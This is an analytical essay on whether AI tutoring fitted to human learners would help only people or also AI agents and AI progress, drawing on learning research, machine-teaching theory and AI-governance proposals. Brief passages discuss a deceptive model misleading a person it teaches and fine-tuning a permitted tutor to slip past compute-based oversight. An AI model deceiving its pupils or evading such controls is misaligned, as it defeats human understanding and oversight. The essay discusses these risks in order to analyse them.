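# Teaching people as an AI capability that might serve only people

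## The claim and the parts of teaching

Teaching means helping someone become able to do something they could not do before. Computer programs have done a little of this for decades, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do it in open conversation by explaining, setting exercises and responding to mistakes. Developers also run the same kind of model as an agent in autonomous operation, where it pursues a goal they give it over many steps without a person directing each one.

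Some people who want AI to strengthen humans rather than replace them hope that the two uses require different abilities. A good teacher takes into account that people forget, can attend to only a little at once, get discouraged and start with common misconceptions. Human-fitted teaching is teaching designed around these facts. An agent repairing software has no pupil and, on this view, nothing to gain from knowing when a twelve-year-old should review a lesson. The claim is therefore that human-fitted teaching has no use in autonomous operation, so improving it helps people without strengthening agents.

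That sentence can carry at least three different assertions, and evidence against one may leave another standing:

- the no-use claim: teaching people has no use for agents;
- the less-use claim: teaching people has some use for agents, but less than it has for people;
- the no-acceleration claim: improving the teaching of people does not speed up AI progress in general.

The no-use claim is the boldest, and one good counterexample would refute it. The less-use claim follows from it if people gain something from the teaching, but can still be true if the no-use claim is false. The no-acceleration claim is a separate one about how fast laboratories build better models. A tutoring method could be useless to an agent at work and still give a laboratory a cheaper way to train its next model. It could also help agents brief one another without speeding up the development of any new model.

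### Why anyone wants such a capability

The motive is differential development, which means speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the helpful ones arrive first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) start from the example of low-emission technology, whose timing relative to other technologies affects how much climate damage occurs, and propose looking for similar opportunities elsewhere, including in AI. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that modest efforts might matter because a small speed-up can reverse the order in which a protective capability and the corresponding dangerous one appear when AI is improving quickly.

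Teaching is already on one such list. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* sorts capabilities into those to limit, those to permit and those to encourage. The most worrying is AI research and development, because fully automating it could make progress extremely fast and leave little time to respond. The capabilities to encourage include "AI for rapid education and tuition", meant to keep decision-makers and the public up to date in a fast-changing world.

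This reasoning holds even if teaching people is of some use to agents. Forethought accepts that it could be worth slightly raising the risk from dangerous capabilities to get more from helpful ones, so a tutor that helped agents slightly and people greatly would still qualify. A capability with no use to agents would be an unusually simple case, because there would be no tradeoff to weigh and it would give no head start to someone trying to fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, a danger Forethought acknowledges.

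The no-acceleration claim depends on whether tutoring is peripheral to core AI progress. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives automated negotiation as an example of a peripheral application. Work on negotiation could speed up the arrival of advanced AI only by adding to hype and investment, and could delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Tutoring is a harder case because teaching a person and training a model might share methods.

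### What teaching consists of

Suppose a child writes 81 − 38 = 57. The tutor first needs subject knowledge, which here means knowing that the answer is 43 and that the standard method borrows a ten. Diagnosis is finding out why the child wrote 57. This produces a learner model, the tutor's estimate of what this student knows, gets wrong and will do next. The tutor uses it to choose the next example or question and to explain borrowing in terms the child can follow, perhaps by swapping one bundle of ten sticks for ten loose ones. The tutor also withholds the answer for a while so that the child can try to reach 43 alone. Finally, the tutor times practice, bringing borrowing back after some days, before the child forgets it.

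These parts differ in how much they depend on the student being human. Teaching that changes with the learner model is student-aware teaching, and the student could be a machine. Diagnosis and choosing the next question seem to be skills of this kind. Timing practice to counter forgetting looks much more like a response to human memory. A single argument about all of teaching will therefore probably be wrong about some parts.

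Researchers who grade AI tutors already score several of the parts separately. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) uses eight dimensions for a tutor's reply to a mistake: identifying the mistake, locating it, revealing the answer, providing guidance, actionability (whether the student can tell what to do next), coherence, tone and human-likeness. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) calls for a factually correct reply that identifies the mistake, withholds the final answer and guides the student in manageable steps. It scores each of four annotations 1, 0.5 or 0 and adds them up, but a factually wrong reply gets a total of 0 regardless of its other qualities. Subject knowledge is therefore a precondition for any score, which complicates any test of the claim, because a model can improve as a tutor just by getting better at mathematics, and that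 helps agents too. Both schemes also grade individual replies, so neither can show whether a tutor brings a topic back at the right time.

Withholding the answer is the part of teaching with the least settled rule. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a student given too little help may flounder and waste time, while one given too much may disengage or fail to form lasting memories. The right amount also depends on what the student already knows, since a fully worked solution that helps a beginner can hinder someone who knows the method. A tutor's mistake of giving away an answer the student was meant to find is called solution leakage.

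### Three human limits

#### Forgetting

A simple model of forgetting treats a memory like a radioactive sample, with a half-life. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, use this form for vocabulary in the language app Duolingo:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here p is the probability that the student recalls the word, t is the time since the last practice, and h is the word's half-life in that student's memory, which is the time p takes to fall from 100% right after practice to 50%. If the half-life is 2 days and the student last practiced 4 days ago, then p = 2^(−4/2) = 2^(−2) = 0.25.

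Practice changes the half-life. Settles and Meeder estimate it from how often the student has seen, recalled and missed the word, and from how difficult the word is. Solving the formula for time then gives a review schedule. A tutor who wants to step in when recall has dropped to 80% should wait about 15 hours if the half-life is 2 days, and about two and a half days once it has grown to 8 days. This agrees with two old findings, that people remember more when they spread practice out, and more still when the gaps gradually lengthen.

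On 12.9 million records of student practice, the half-life model's predicted recall rate missed the observed one by 0.128 on average, against 0.235 for the flashcard rule Duolingo had been using. Predicting the overall average for every word would have missed by 0.175, so the gain from modelling individual memories is fairly modest. A tutor needs some estimate of forgetting, and the half-life is a convenient one, but the curve behind it is a simplification. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, assembled 916 sets of retention data and compared five other curve shapes, including a straight line. Their earlier work had found that well-learned material can fade along a straight line, while less well-known material follows a curve that flattens with time.

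#### Attention

Working memory is the small mental workspace in which a person holds and manipulates information. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a short psychological review, puts its central store at 3 to 5 meaningful items for young adults. Multiplying 47 × 36 without paper, for example, requires keeping both numbers in mind, working out 6 × 47 = 282, and remembering that result while working out 30 × 47 = 1,410, so that the two can be added. Each step is easy, but most people fail because they forget one number while working out another, which writing the numbers down prevents.

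Teaching can overload the same workspace. Cognitive load theory, as *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* restates it, separates the load that belongs to the task from the load that poor instruction adds, for example by putting a diagram on one page and its labels on another. When the total exceeds capacity, the student stores less in long-term memory. Better design reduces the load from instruction, and prior knowledge reduces the load from the task, because an expert can treat several items as one familiar pattern, while a beginner has to handle each one separately.

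The standard remedy for beginners is the worked example, a problem with its solution written out. If worked examples help by sparing working memory, they should most help people with the least of it, but *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* reports that the evidence does not support that prediction. Possible reasons include students finding their own ways to offload the work, or tasks being so demanding that differences between people stop mattering. So a method can work on humans without proof that it works by easing a human limit, and if it works for some other reason, it might also work on other learners.

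#### Misconceptions

The child who wrote 57 for 81 − 38 was probably following a wrong rule rather than guessing. In the ones column, 1 − 8 looked impossible, so the child took 1 from 8 and wrote 7. In the tens column, 8 − 3 gave 5. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began cataloguing such errors in the 1970s with a diagnostic program called BUGGY. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists this one as "smaller from larger". It calls a systematic error a bug, and holds anyone who says a student has one to a strict standard. They must predict the exact digits of the student's wrong answers across a whole test. A child with this bug, for example, should answer 62 − 27 with 45.

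The catalogue shows why diagnosis depends on the choice of questions. Another bug on the list affects only columns with a zero on top, where the student copies down the bottom digit. Both bugs produce 67 for 80 − 27, so a tutor who asks only that question learns that something is wrong but cannot tell which lesson to give. For 81 − 38, a child with the first bug writes 57, while a child with the second borrows correctly and writes 43.

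In Brown and VanLehn's account, bugs arise when a student who lacks a step of the procedure gets stuck and improvises a repair. Two children who both lack the rule for borrowing can therefore behave differently. One may swap the digits and carry on, while the other stops at the first column that needs a borrow. The visible error is only a clue to the missing knowledge. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* reserves "misconception" for errors that violate a principle of the subject. By that definition, the answer 57 is a misconception if the child believes subtraction means finding the gap between two digits, and a faulty procedure if the child has merely patched a forgotten step.

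### Practice performance and unaided performance

A child who does homework with a chatbot's help may get every answer right. Those answers reflect practice performance, which is how well a learner does on tasks while the AI's help is available. The measure of learning that matters for the claim is unaided performance, or how well the learner does later without the AI.

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer to new situations, and performance as what one can observe during practice or straight after it. People can improve in one without a matching improvement in the other. In a 1929 experiment, one group stopped studying a word list as soon as they could recall all of it, while another continued for as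 many trials again. The second group could already recall every word before the extra trials, yet they remembered more than the first group on tests up to 28 days later. Cramming usually raises performance in the short term, but spreading the same work out usually produces more lasting learning. The paper also reports that the conditions that cause the most errors in practice often produce the most learning.

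Students are poor judges of which methods teach them best. They tend to take fluent practice as a sign of learning, so they may prefer the worse method. Ratings and time spent in an app are therefore weak evidence that a tutor teaches. When Settles and Meeder tested their forgetting model on live Duolingo users, the main result was a 12% rise in daily engagement, which does not measure how much the users remembered.

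Delaying the test matters as much as taking the AI away. If a student's memory of a word has a half-life of 2 days, the student has about a 99% chance of recalling it an hour after the lesson and about a 9% chance a week later. A test at the end of the session catches solution leakage but is a poor measure of forgetting.

Another reason to measure unaided performance, specific to this claim, is that it excludes the machine's own problem-solving. A practice score measures the person and the machine together, so a model can raise it just by solving the problem, which is what agents are for. Anyone who counted practice scores as teaching would find that "teaching" and agent ability rise together, but would learn nothing about either from that result.

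### What would count against each version

An agent that completes more of its own work because it has become better at some part of teaching would be evidence against the no-use claim. The likely places to look are agents that hand part of a task to another AI agent (a subagent) and agents that need a person to carry out a step. The comparison has to hold subject knowledge fixed, because otherwise the better agent may simply know more. If the pupil was a machine, a defender of the claim can still reply that the useful skill was student-aware teaching and had nothing to do with human limits. That reply fails if the agent succeeded by allowing for a person's limited attention or mistaken beliefs.

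The less-use claim is a comparison, so one example cannot settle it. It would be weakened if a given improvement in teaching helped agents as much as people. To test this, researchers would need to compare agents' gains in task completion with people's gains in test scores, and the two have no common unit. The claim would also be weakened if people gained little from better teaching. If better AI tutors raised people's performance during practice but not their unaided performance, even a small benefit to agents could outweigh the benefit to people.

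If a rule for choosing a pupil's next exercise also let developers train an equally good model with much less computing power, that would be evidence against the no-acceleration claim. Distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs or output probabilities of a teacher model, is an obvious place to apply such a rule. A large flow of investment from tutoring products into general models would also count against the claim. Either effect would have to be large, because a small saving in training time would refute the claim only on the most literal reading.

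## The case that teaching people serves only people

The case that teaching people serves only people starts from a difference in purpose. An AI agent working autonomously has finished its job when the software runs or the booking goes through, while a tutor's job is to leave the student able to do the work alone. If a child writes 57 for 81 − 38, the tutor has finished when the child can do such sums next month without the tablet.

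### The argument in steps

1. Teaching aims at a lasting change in a person. An agent aims at a change in its task, and what the people around it can do afterwards is no part of that aim.
2. Beyond the subject itself, what makes teaching hard is the human learner, and software has ways around the human limits. An agent that might lose track of a fact can write it in a file and read it back word for word. If there is too much to attend to, copies of the agent can each take a part. If a model has learned something false, its developers can retrain it once and correct every copy.
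3. Much of a tutor's skill lies in holding back the answer. An agent that needs the answer should simply use it, because hinting would cost time and gain nothing.
4. So the skills peculiar to teaching people would be dead weight in an agent, and improving them helps only people.

Teaching people can take more time than it saves. If it takes 20 minutes to teach a colleague to fill in a form alone, and 2 minutes to dictate the entries each time, teaching saves time only from the eleventh form on. An agent that works with someone for an afternoon will rarely reach an eleventh form, and it can give another program a file of instructions in seconds. The argument is weaker for an agent that directs the same people's work for months.

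Software can escape these human limits more easily than people can, but it does not always escape them. Notes help an agent only if it finds the right one at the right moment, and an agent halfway through a job normally cannot wait for its developers to retrain it.

Even if every step of the argument holds, the conclusion covers only part of teaching, since subject knowledge helps agents and diagnosis may too. A defender can reasonably exclude both and limit the claim to timing practice, pacing explanations, holding back answers and keeping a discouraged student going. But if the defender excludes every skill that turns out to help an agent, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer helps in deciding what to build. The claim matters only if improving the remaining skills alone would noticeably raise people's unaided performance.

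### Why people would need the teaching

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold, suggests that people will not necessarily learn from machines just because the machines get better. It works at a superhuman level, but according to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), its discoveries have not yet become new human intuitions, while those of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero have. A machine's strategy can spread only if people can recognise it as better, learn it and pass it on, and making the machine more capable does not guarantee this. However, AlphaFold was not built to explain itself, so a model that can hold a conversation might not have the same trouble.

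Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the model itself should do the teaching. Interpretability is the study of how AI models arrive at what they do, and researchers usually pursue it by examining a model's internal parts. Kim and colleagues instead describe a long conversation in which the AI builds a learner model, a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands. The AI fits its explanations to this picture and sometimes offers them without being asked. If the user has said that they know nothing about gravitational waves, later explanations allow for it. Without a learner model, the AI has to guess what to explain, and succeeds by luck or by explaining everything at length.

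Teaching is meant to let people keep up with what models have learned. Interpretability researchers mostly value an explanation for what it lets them do next, such as fix a fault. Kim and colleagues also value understanding for its own sake, because it gives people a better chance of keeping up with increasingly complex models. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. Their example is a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. A model with this information could use puzzles at that player's level to introduce an idea that no human player has had.

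They also suggest how to test whether the teaching worked. Let x be a question, y an answer to it, and c the model's verdict on the answer, so that

c = f(x, y)

where f stands for the model's own notion of, say, a good answer. After the conversation, the person sees new examples and predicts the verdict. The more often the prediction matches c, the better the person has understood f. Someone who has learned that the model likes flowery language, for instance, should be able to pick out the answers it will rate highly. Provided the person makes the predictions without the model's help, this measures unaided performance. So far it is a research proposal with hypothetical examples, and it does not establish that models can teach this way.

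The proposal also depends on a cooperative model, as Kim and colleagues concede. A deceptive model could mislead its pupil, and even an honest one may be unable to explain its own behavior. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, which they saw as a window in which to develop the method. For high-stakes safety checks, they think examining a model's internals may be the better choice. As a partial remedy, they suggest questioning the model while researchers alter its internal workings, so that a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see. Cooperation matters for the whole case because a model that can identify what its pupil misunderstands can also predict what the pupil is likely to miss.

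One of their examples counts against the no-acceleration claim. They imagine a model trained on the full history of an AI project, including its experiments, code changes, failures and discussions. The model identifies what the developers have not yet understood, points out patterns they overlooked, and suggests how to debug the next version. Although the lessons are suited to humans, the likely result is faster AI development. Teaching can therefore speed up AI through the people who build it, even if no agent uses the teaching. A tutor that teaches subtraction to seven-year-olds has no such effect for many years, so whether the no-acceleration claim is true of a tutor depends partly on whom it teaches.

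### Who holds which version

In a Forethought note, the philosopher William MacAskill lists rapid education and tuition among the AI capabilities to encourage. The others include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and help with reaching agreements, and he suggests calling the whole set "artificial wisdom". He expects automated AI research to bring very fast progress, during which human intellectual abilities would barely speed up. Tools that inform and instruct decision-makers would let them keep up for longer and make better decisions in the early stages. He would like such tools to become superhuman in their own narrow fields, as chess programs have, before more general or more dangerous systems arrive. Sharing the tools might also give countries outside an international AI project less reason to race.

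MacAskill does not say that agents have no use for teaching, and the recommendation needs only a favourable balance of benefit over risk.

The no-acceleration claim is closest to the view of Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's work on AI tools for existential security. Besides peripheral applications such as automated negotiation, they discuss ones that could feed back into core AI progress, for instance by automating research in one field in a way that helps automate it in another. They would count any resulting speed-up of AI in general as a downside and weigh it against the benefit of having the application sooner. They do not mention teaching there, so extending the argument about peripheral applications to tutors is an inference, which is reasonable for a tutor of primary-school arithmetic but poor for a tutor of machine-learning engineers.

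In a podcast conversation about the work, Vaintrob called AI for tutoring children probably quite beneficial but left it off the list of priorities, which was for tools that help humanity through existential challenges in the near future. Forethought has since moved closer to teaching. Its *Design Sketches* (2026) describes personalised learning systems that agree on a goal with the user, test what the user already knows, build a curriculum around the gaps and revise it as the user progresses. The rationale is that decision-makers know less than they could because learning takes effort and attention is scarce. The sketch recommends this human-fitted teaching without claiming that it would be useless to AI agents.

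Among economists who want AI to raise the value of human work, Chandar makes perhaps the boldest claim, arguing in *Learning is Augmentation* that technologies which improve learning "unambiguously" increase the set of tasks a worker can perform. Chandar's main evidence is the spread of secondary schooling in the United States. Fewer than 10% of young Americans finished secondary school in 1910, but by 1940, 73% of those aged 14 to 17 were enrolled in high school, and strong growth in productivity and wages followed. This evidence concerns what people gain and doesn't address what AI agents might gain. Chandar also accepts that new models tend to improve at almost everything at once, which could make it hard to strengthen the abilities that help workers without also strengthening those that replace them.

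Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, see great unused potential in AI that helps people acquire skills faster, but they do not think the technology alone determines whom it serves. They compare an assistant that guides cleaning staff through their tasks and aims to build their autonomy with the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technically and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". If they are right about instruction in general, the same ability can be used to build workers' autonomy or to control them, and the no-use claim is wrong to separate these uses by capability rather than by intention.

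No one seems to have defended in print the claim that teaching people serves only people, perhaps because the arguments of those who come closest to it don't depend on it. The lack of a defender mostly suggests that the claim is untested, rather than that it is wrong.

### Turning a permitted tutor into a dangerous model

Suppose an international agreement permits AI tutors but restricts AI that can do AI research. Someone could fine-tune a permitted model, training it further on a modest amount of new data, until it can do what the agreement forbids. MacAskill raises this problem for his own proposal, which would restrict training runs that both exceed a threshold of computing power and aim at especially dangerous capabilities, above all the automation of AI research. Few organisations can afford runs of that size, so close oversight looks feasible, with regular audits and penalties as severe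 as prison. But fine-tuning needs far less computing power, so inspectors who look for giant training runs could miss it. MacAskill accepts that the problem may prove too difficult, and falls back on the tradeoff between benefit and risk.

A stronger answer distinguishes the tutor from the model underneath it. Forethought expects developers to build specialised tools by adding task-specific data to frontier models, the most capable general models. If a frontier model is already available, someone who wants to misuse it doesn't need the tutor. The tutor adds only what comes from the tutoring data, and if the no-use claim is right, that addition is harmless, since knowing when to review a spelling list does not help anyone design chips. The danger then comes from releasing the frontier model, whatever people use it for. The objection holds only when demand for tutors persuades a company to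 release a capable model it would otherwise have kept to itself.

An AI assistant could also harm the people it helps, because their work with it leaves a record of their judgement, and a company can train its next model on that record to need them less. Vincent argues in *augmentation is a data flow problem* that the ability that makes a system a useful assistant often makes it a useful replacement, and doubts that developers can prevent this by building a model that only assists.

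How far this applies to a tutor depends on the pupil. A model learns little about subtraction from a child's mistakes, but a tutor for working adults could collect more useful data. In Forethought's sketch, the system follows users around their digital environment to learn about their work, and a record of an expert's working day is just what the next model would need to do that work. Vincent's remedy is to give people control over such data. For a tutor, that could mean keeping records of lessons and work out of later training, which depends more on contracts and law than on how the tutor teaches.

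### Whether the market would do it anyway

Even if teaching people served only people, a deliberate effort to improve it might achieve nothing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe how market forces could overwhelm such an effort. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Charity or government funding may replace money a company would have spent on the same thing. Cheaper AI may later let anyone repeat the work at almost no cost, or a new generation of models may make it irrelevant. If all this is true of tutoring, the three versions of the claim could still be correct, but nobody would have a reason to act differently because of them.

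They reply that markets leave gaps and take time, perhaps a year or two, to adjust. In the main paper, Forethought does not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. The gain may be a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, but could be many months or even years for those the market neglects. Vaintrob argues that even a short lead can matter, because a tool that the next general model will make obsolete can still be valuable if people need it before that model arrives.

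Teaching probably falls on both sides of this divide. Help with homework has an obvious market. Teaching that improves how students perform without help is harder to sell, because students tend to take smooth practice as a sign of learning and may pay for the wrong product. Forethought expects that many people will not care enough to seek out tools like its learning system, and these tools would also have to compete with ordinary chatbots. The decision-makers MacAskill most wants to keep informed are a small market, and Vaintrob lists officials and policy-makers among the users who will not spend much on technology.

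Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that companies systematically underinvest in AI that extends workers' skills, partly because leading firms see more profit in automating expertise and partly because the field prizes machines that exceed all human abilities. They acknowledge that the evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates of the imbalance exist. Chandar thinks the leading AI companies may lack both the incentive and the capacity to build systems for retraining workers, which would leave room for new firms working with governments.

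Some of the work is also hard for AI progress to make obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend investing where automation will come slowly, such as in experiments limited by the speed of biological processes, and in high-quality datasets, which stay useful longer than improvements tailored to one model. Data on human learning fits both descriptions. Finding out what a pupil remembers after three months takes three months, however fast AI advances, and a large dataset of such results would still be useful to whoever builds the next tutor. If dedicated tutors turn out no better than ordinary chatbots, Forethought would instead press chatbot companies to improve how their products teach.

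## The case that teaching is one skill for any learner

The opposing position defines teaching by what the teacher does, which is to work out what state a learner is in and choose input that moves the learner towards a target. The learner can be a person or a program. A tutor who sees a pupil answer 57 to 81 − 38 has to pick the next sum, just as an engineer whose spam filter has let a fake invoice through has to pick the next training examples. If both are using the same skill, research that improves tutoring should also help people train programs and help any agent correct another.

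### Teaching as an optimisation

Computer scientists call the mathematical version of this idea machine teaching. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines the problem as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and a given target. Ordinary machine learning starts with data and looks for a model, while machine teaching starts with the model and looks for data. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the general problem as

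minimise R(θ̂) + η × C(D), where θ̂ = A(D)

D is the set of examples the teacher shows. A is the learner, treated as a rule that turns examples into a conclusion θ̂. R measures how far that conclusion is from the target, C measures the effort the lesson takes, and η sets how much that effort matters. C can count the examples or give more weight to those that a human student finds hard to absorb.

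A teacher who already knows the answer still needs to find good examples, because they often can't pass the answer on directly. A geologist may know exactly how to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic, but can only show students well-chosen rocks. With programs there is often an easier way, because an engineer can copy one program's parameters into another of the same design. Teaching by example matters between machines mainly when such copying is impossible, either because the designs differ or because the "teacher" is an attacker slipping bad examples into someone else's training data.

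Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, had earlier asked how many examples a lesson needs. Suppose a learner knows that, of ten mushrooms, either all are safe or exactly one is poisonous. The teacher can teach that the third is poisonous by showing only that one, but has to show all ten to teach that all are safe, because any mushroom left out could be the poisonous one. The teaching dimension of a set of possibilities is the minimum number of examples needed to teach the hardest of them, which here is ten. If the learner could rule out "all safe" in advance, the teaching dimension would drop to one.

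Goldman and Kearns require the lesson to work for every learner whose conclusions agree with the examples. This prevents cheating, such as a private agreement that showing the third mushroom means "the third answer on our list". It also means the teacher doesn't need to know how the learner reasons. If all teaching were like this, one lesson would serve both people and programs, and teaching humans would not be a separate skill.

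### Finding a cut-off on a line

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the power of a teacher with a very simple task. Every number from 0 to 1 is labelled negative if it falls below some cut-off, say 0.3, and positive otherwise. The learner has to locate the cut-off to within 0.001.

- With random examples, the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative and the lowest positive seen so far. Among n random examples the typical gap is about 1/n, so the learner needs about 1,000.
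- A learner who chooses the questions can ask about 0.5, hear "positive", ask about 0.25, hear "negative", and halve the remaining interval each time. Ten questions leave an interval of 1/1,024.
- A teacher who knows the answer shows 0.2995 as negative and 0.3005 as positive. Any cut-off that fits both is within 0.001 of the truth, so 2 examples are enough.

For an accuracy of one millionth, the first learner would need about a million examples and the second about 20 questions, but the teacher would still need only 2.

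The comparison overstates the teacher's advantage because it leaves out the work of finding the cut-off. A laboratory can hope for this kind of saving only when it passes on an ability that some model or person already has, which limits how strongly the example counts against the no-acceleration claim.

The two-example lesson also depends on a learner that keeps every possibility consistent with the examples and rejects the rest. Modern programs mostly don't work this way. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that they settle on a single answer by optimisation, so the classic analysis does not apply to them. Suppose the target is a line through the origin with slope 1, and the teacher may show one point. A learner that simply fits the data gets the slope right from the point (1, 1). Many programs also penalise large slopes so as not to overreact to a few examples.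 If the penalty has strength λ, a single point (x, y) produces

slope = xy / (x² + λ)

With λ = 1, a learner shown the point (1, 1) infers a slope of only 1/2. The teacher can correct for this by showing (1, 2), which is not on the true line but leads the learner to a slope of exactly 1. A teacher who uses only true examples can get close with a distant point such as (10, 10), which gives 0.99. But if the learner's penalty λ is really 2, (1, 2) gives 2/3, and the teacher should have shown (1, 3).

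Even two very similar programs can need different lessons, so a teacher with the wrong learner model will teach the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a teacher who doesn't know λ should show the learner a few points, ask for a prediction and estimate λ from the reply. A tutor does much the same when setting 62 − 27 to find out whether a child has a borrowing bug. This supports the one-skill view better than the two-example lesson does, because the teacher has to diagnose the program it is teaching.

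### Learners who mix up close cases

The two examples that teach an ideal learner well, one just on each side of the cut-off, can teach people badly. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) asked people to sort lines into two groups by length. They modelled people as sorting each new line by recalling similar earlier lines and the groups those belonged to. One parameter reflects how much a person can retrieve from memory for each decision. They set it to match data from human learners, then made a second version with the parameter ten times higher to represent a learner with practically unlimited retrieval.

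They ran the same optimisation for both versions and compared the resulting lessons with random examples. The predicted error rates on new lines were:

| Training examples | Limited learner | Unlimited learner |
|---|---|---|
| Clumped far from the cut-off | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outwards from the cut-off | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clumped next to the cut-off | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

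No learner could do better than 21.6%, because the correct answers in the test were partly random. The unlimited learner did equally well with all three designed lessons, but the limited learner did worse with examples next to the cut-off than with random ones.

Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people on 20 lines each and tested them on 60 more without feedback. The people behaved like the limited learner. Those who saw only examples next to the cut-off did worse than those who saw random ones, and those who saw the far and spread-out examples did best. The benefit was small. In a 2015 talk, Zhu put test accuracy at 72.5% with the designed lesson and 69.8% with random examples.

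When Patil and colleagues showed participants the two closest training lines side by side, 97% correctly picked the longer one. Participants could see the difference, but they failed because they confused the lines in memory, where each new line reminded them of examples from the wrong group.

A reviewer for NIPS, which published the study, objected that the search for good lessons had tidy examples built into it, and that the only untidy comparison was the random set. This is a fair reason not to call the far examples optimal, especially since they did not differ significantly from the spread-out ones, but it does not affect the finding that examples right next to the cut-off are bad for people.

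In the right-hand column of the table, the unlimited learner does as well with the lesson designed for people as with the other designed lessons, which is roughly what the no-use claim predicts. This doesn't hold for every program, though. The learner in the cut-off example may choose any cut-off between the two clumps, so if the clumps are far apart, its choice may be far from the true cut-off.

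Clear examples can also have an advantage that does not depend on poor memory. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants first arranged photographs of the objects from least to most graspable. When they taught, twenty began with the most graspable object, six began with the least graspable, and none began near their own cut-off between graspable and not graspable. The robot was not learning, so the experiment shows only how people choose to teach.

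Khan and colleagues suggest that people assume a learner doesn't yet know which feature matters. Two objects near the cut-off are almost equally graspable but may differ in colour, weight and shape, so the learner could easily infer a rule about colour instead. In their model, every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the learner chooses at random among the simple rules that fit both examples. If graspability is the only feature, a pair at the cut-off brings the error close to 0, while a pair at the extremes leaves it at 25%. If the two objects also differ by a total of 1 on irrelevant features, the pair at the cut-off leaves an error of 50%, no better than guessing, and the extreme pair lowers it to 37.5%. The extreme pair is now the better lesson, for a reason that applies equally to a program considering many features. Some teaching that looks fitted to humans may therefore be good teaching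 for any learner that doesn't know which feature matters.

### Discovering what a student wrongly believes

In these examples the teacher mostly knows what kind of learner it has, but a real tutor has to find out during the lesson. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) introduces ADAPT, a test of this ability. The teacher asks a question, the student guesses, and the teacher reveals the correct answer before choosing the next question. The teacher is not allowed to explain anything.

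ADAPT includes simulated students, small programs that start out with different mistaken ideas. In the fractions task, one type multiplies fractions by a rule that belongs to addition and answers 1/5 × 2/5 with 2/5. Another adds them by a rule that belongs to multiplication and answers 1/2 + 1/4 with 2/6. Each student assigns a probability to every procedure h that it might follow, and its type α determines the probabilities it starts with. After each example it updates them by Bayes' rule:

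p(h | examples) ∝ p(h | α) × p(examples | h)

Procedures that predicted the correct answers gain probability at the expense of the others.

Ross and Andreas also built a teacher, ATOM. In each round, it finds the student type that best explains the guesses so far, then picks the example that would most increase the probability that such a student assigns to the correct procedure. A student who answers 1/5 × 2/5 with 2/5 will tend to get more multiplication problems with equal denominators, where the mistake shows up.

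With simulated students, ATOM taught almost as efficiently as a teacher who knew the student's type from the start, and better than one who guessed the type initially and never revised the guess. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did better than random questions but worse than these three teachers. On a task about numerical functions, its accuracy in identifying the student's type fell from 64% after ten examples to 53% after forty, where chance was 50%. By then the students had mostly learned the function, and GPT-4 seemed to give too much weight to their recent answers.

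For the human experiment, Ross and Andreas recruited people with some programming experience and gave them ten minutes to understand a "mystery machine". The machine accepts some numbers and rejects others, and turns each accepted number x into a × x + b. A note from a fictitious Dr. Smith contained one true hint and one false one, so that each participant began with a wrong idea about either b or which numbers the machine accepts. Each teacher taught five sessions for each of the 22 combinations of machine and wrong idea.

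Over the session, participants' guesses about the machine were roughly a third more accurate with ATOM or GPT-4 than with random examples. All the gain came from participants who were wrong about which numbers the machine accepts. For those who were wrong about b, the choice of teacher made no significant difference.

ATOM identified the participant's wrong idea 71.33% of the time and GPT-4 only 52.61%, yet the two taught about equally well, so GPT-4 must have made up for its poor diagnosis in some other way. Ross and Andreas point out that it tended to begin with small numbers and move to larger ones, which probably suits people, who have to do the arithmetic. ATOM began with larger numbers because they rule out more wrong formulas, an order that makes sense for a student that calculates without effort. GPT-4's teaching seems to have drawn on knowledge about people that ATOM's equations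 left out, and this knowledge would be of little use with a student that isn't human.

Ross and Andreas also tried giving ATOM's diagnosis to GPT-4, but the combination did no better than either teacher alone. Their experiment is a limited guide to tutoring, because a false hint read a few minutes earlier is probably much easier to unlearn than a subtraction rule a child has used for months.

### Whether language models work out what a learner knows

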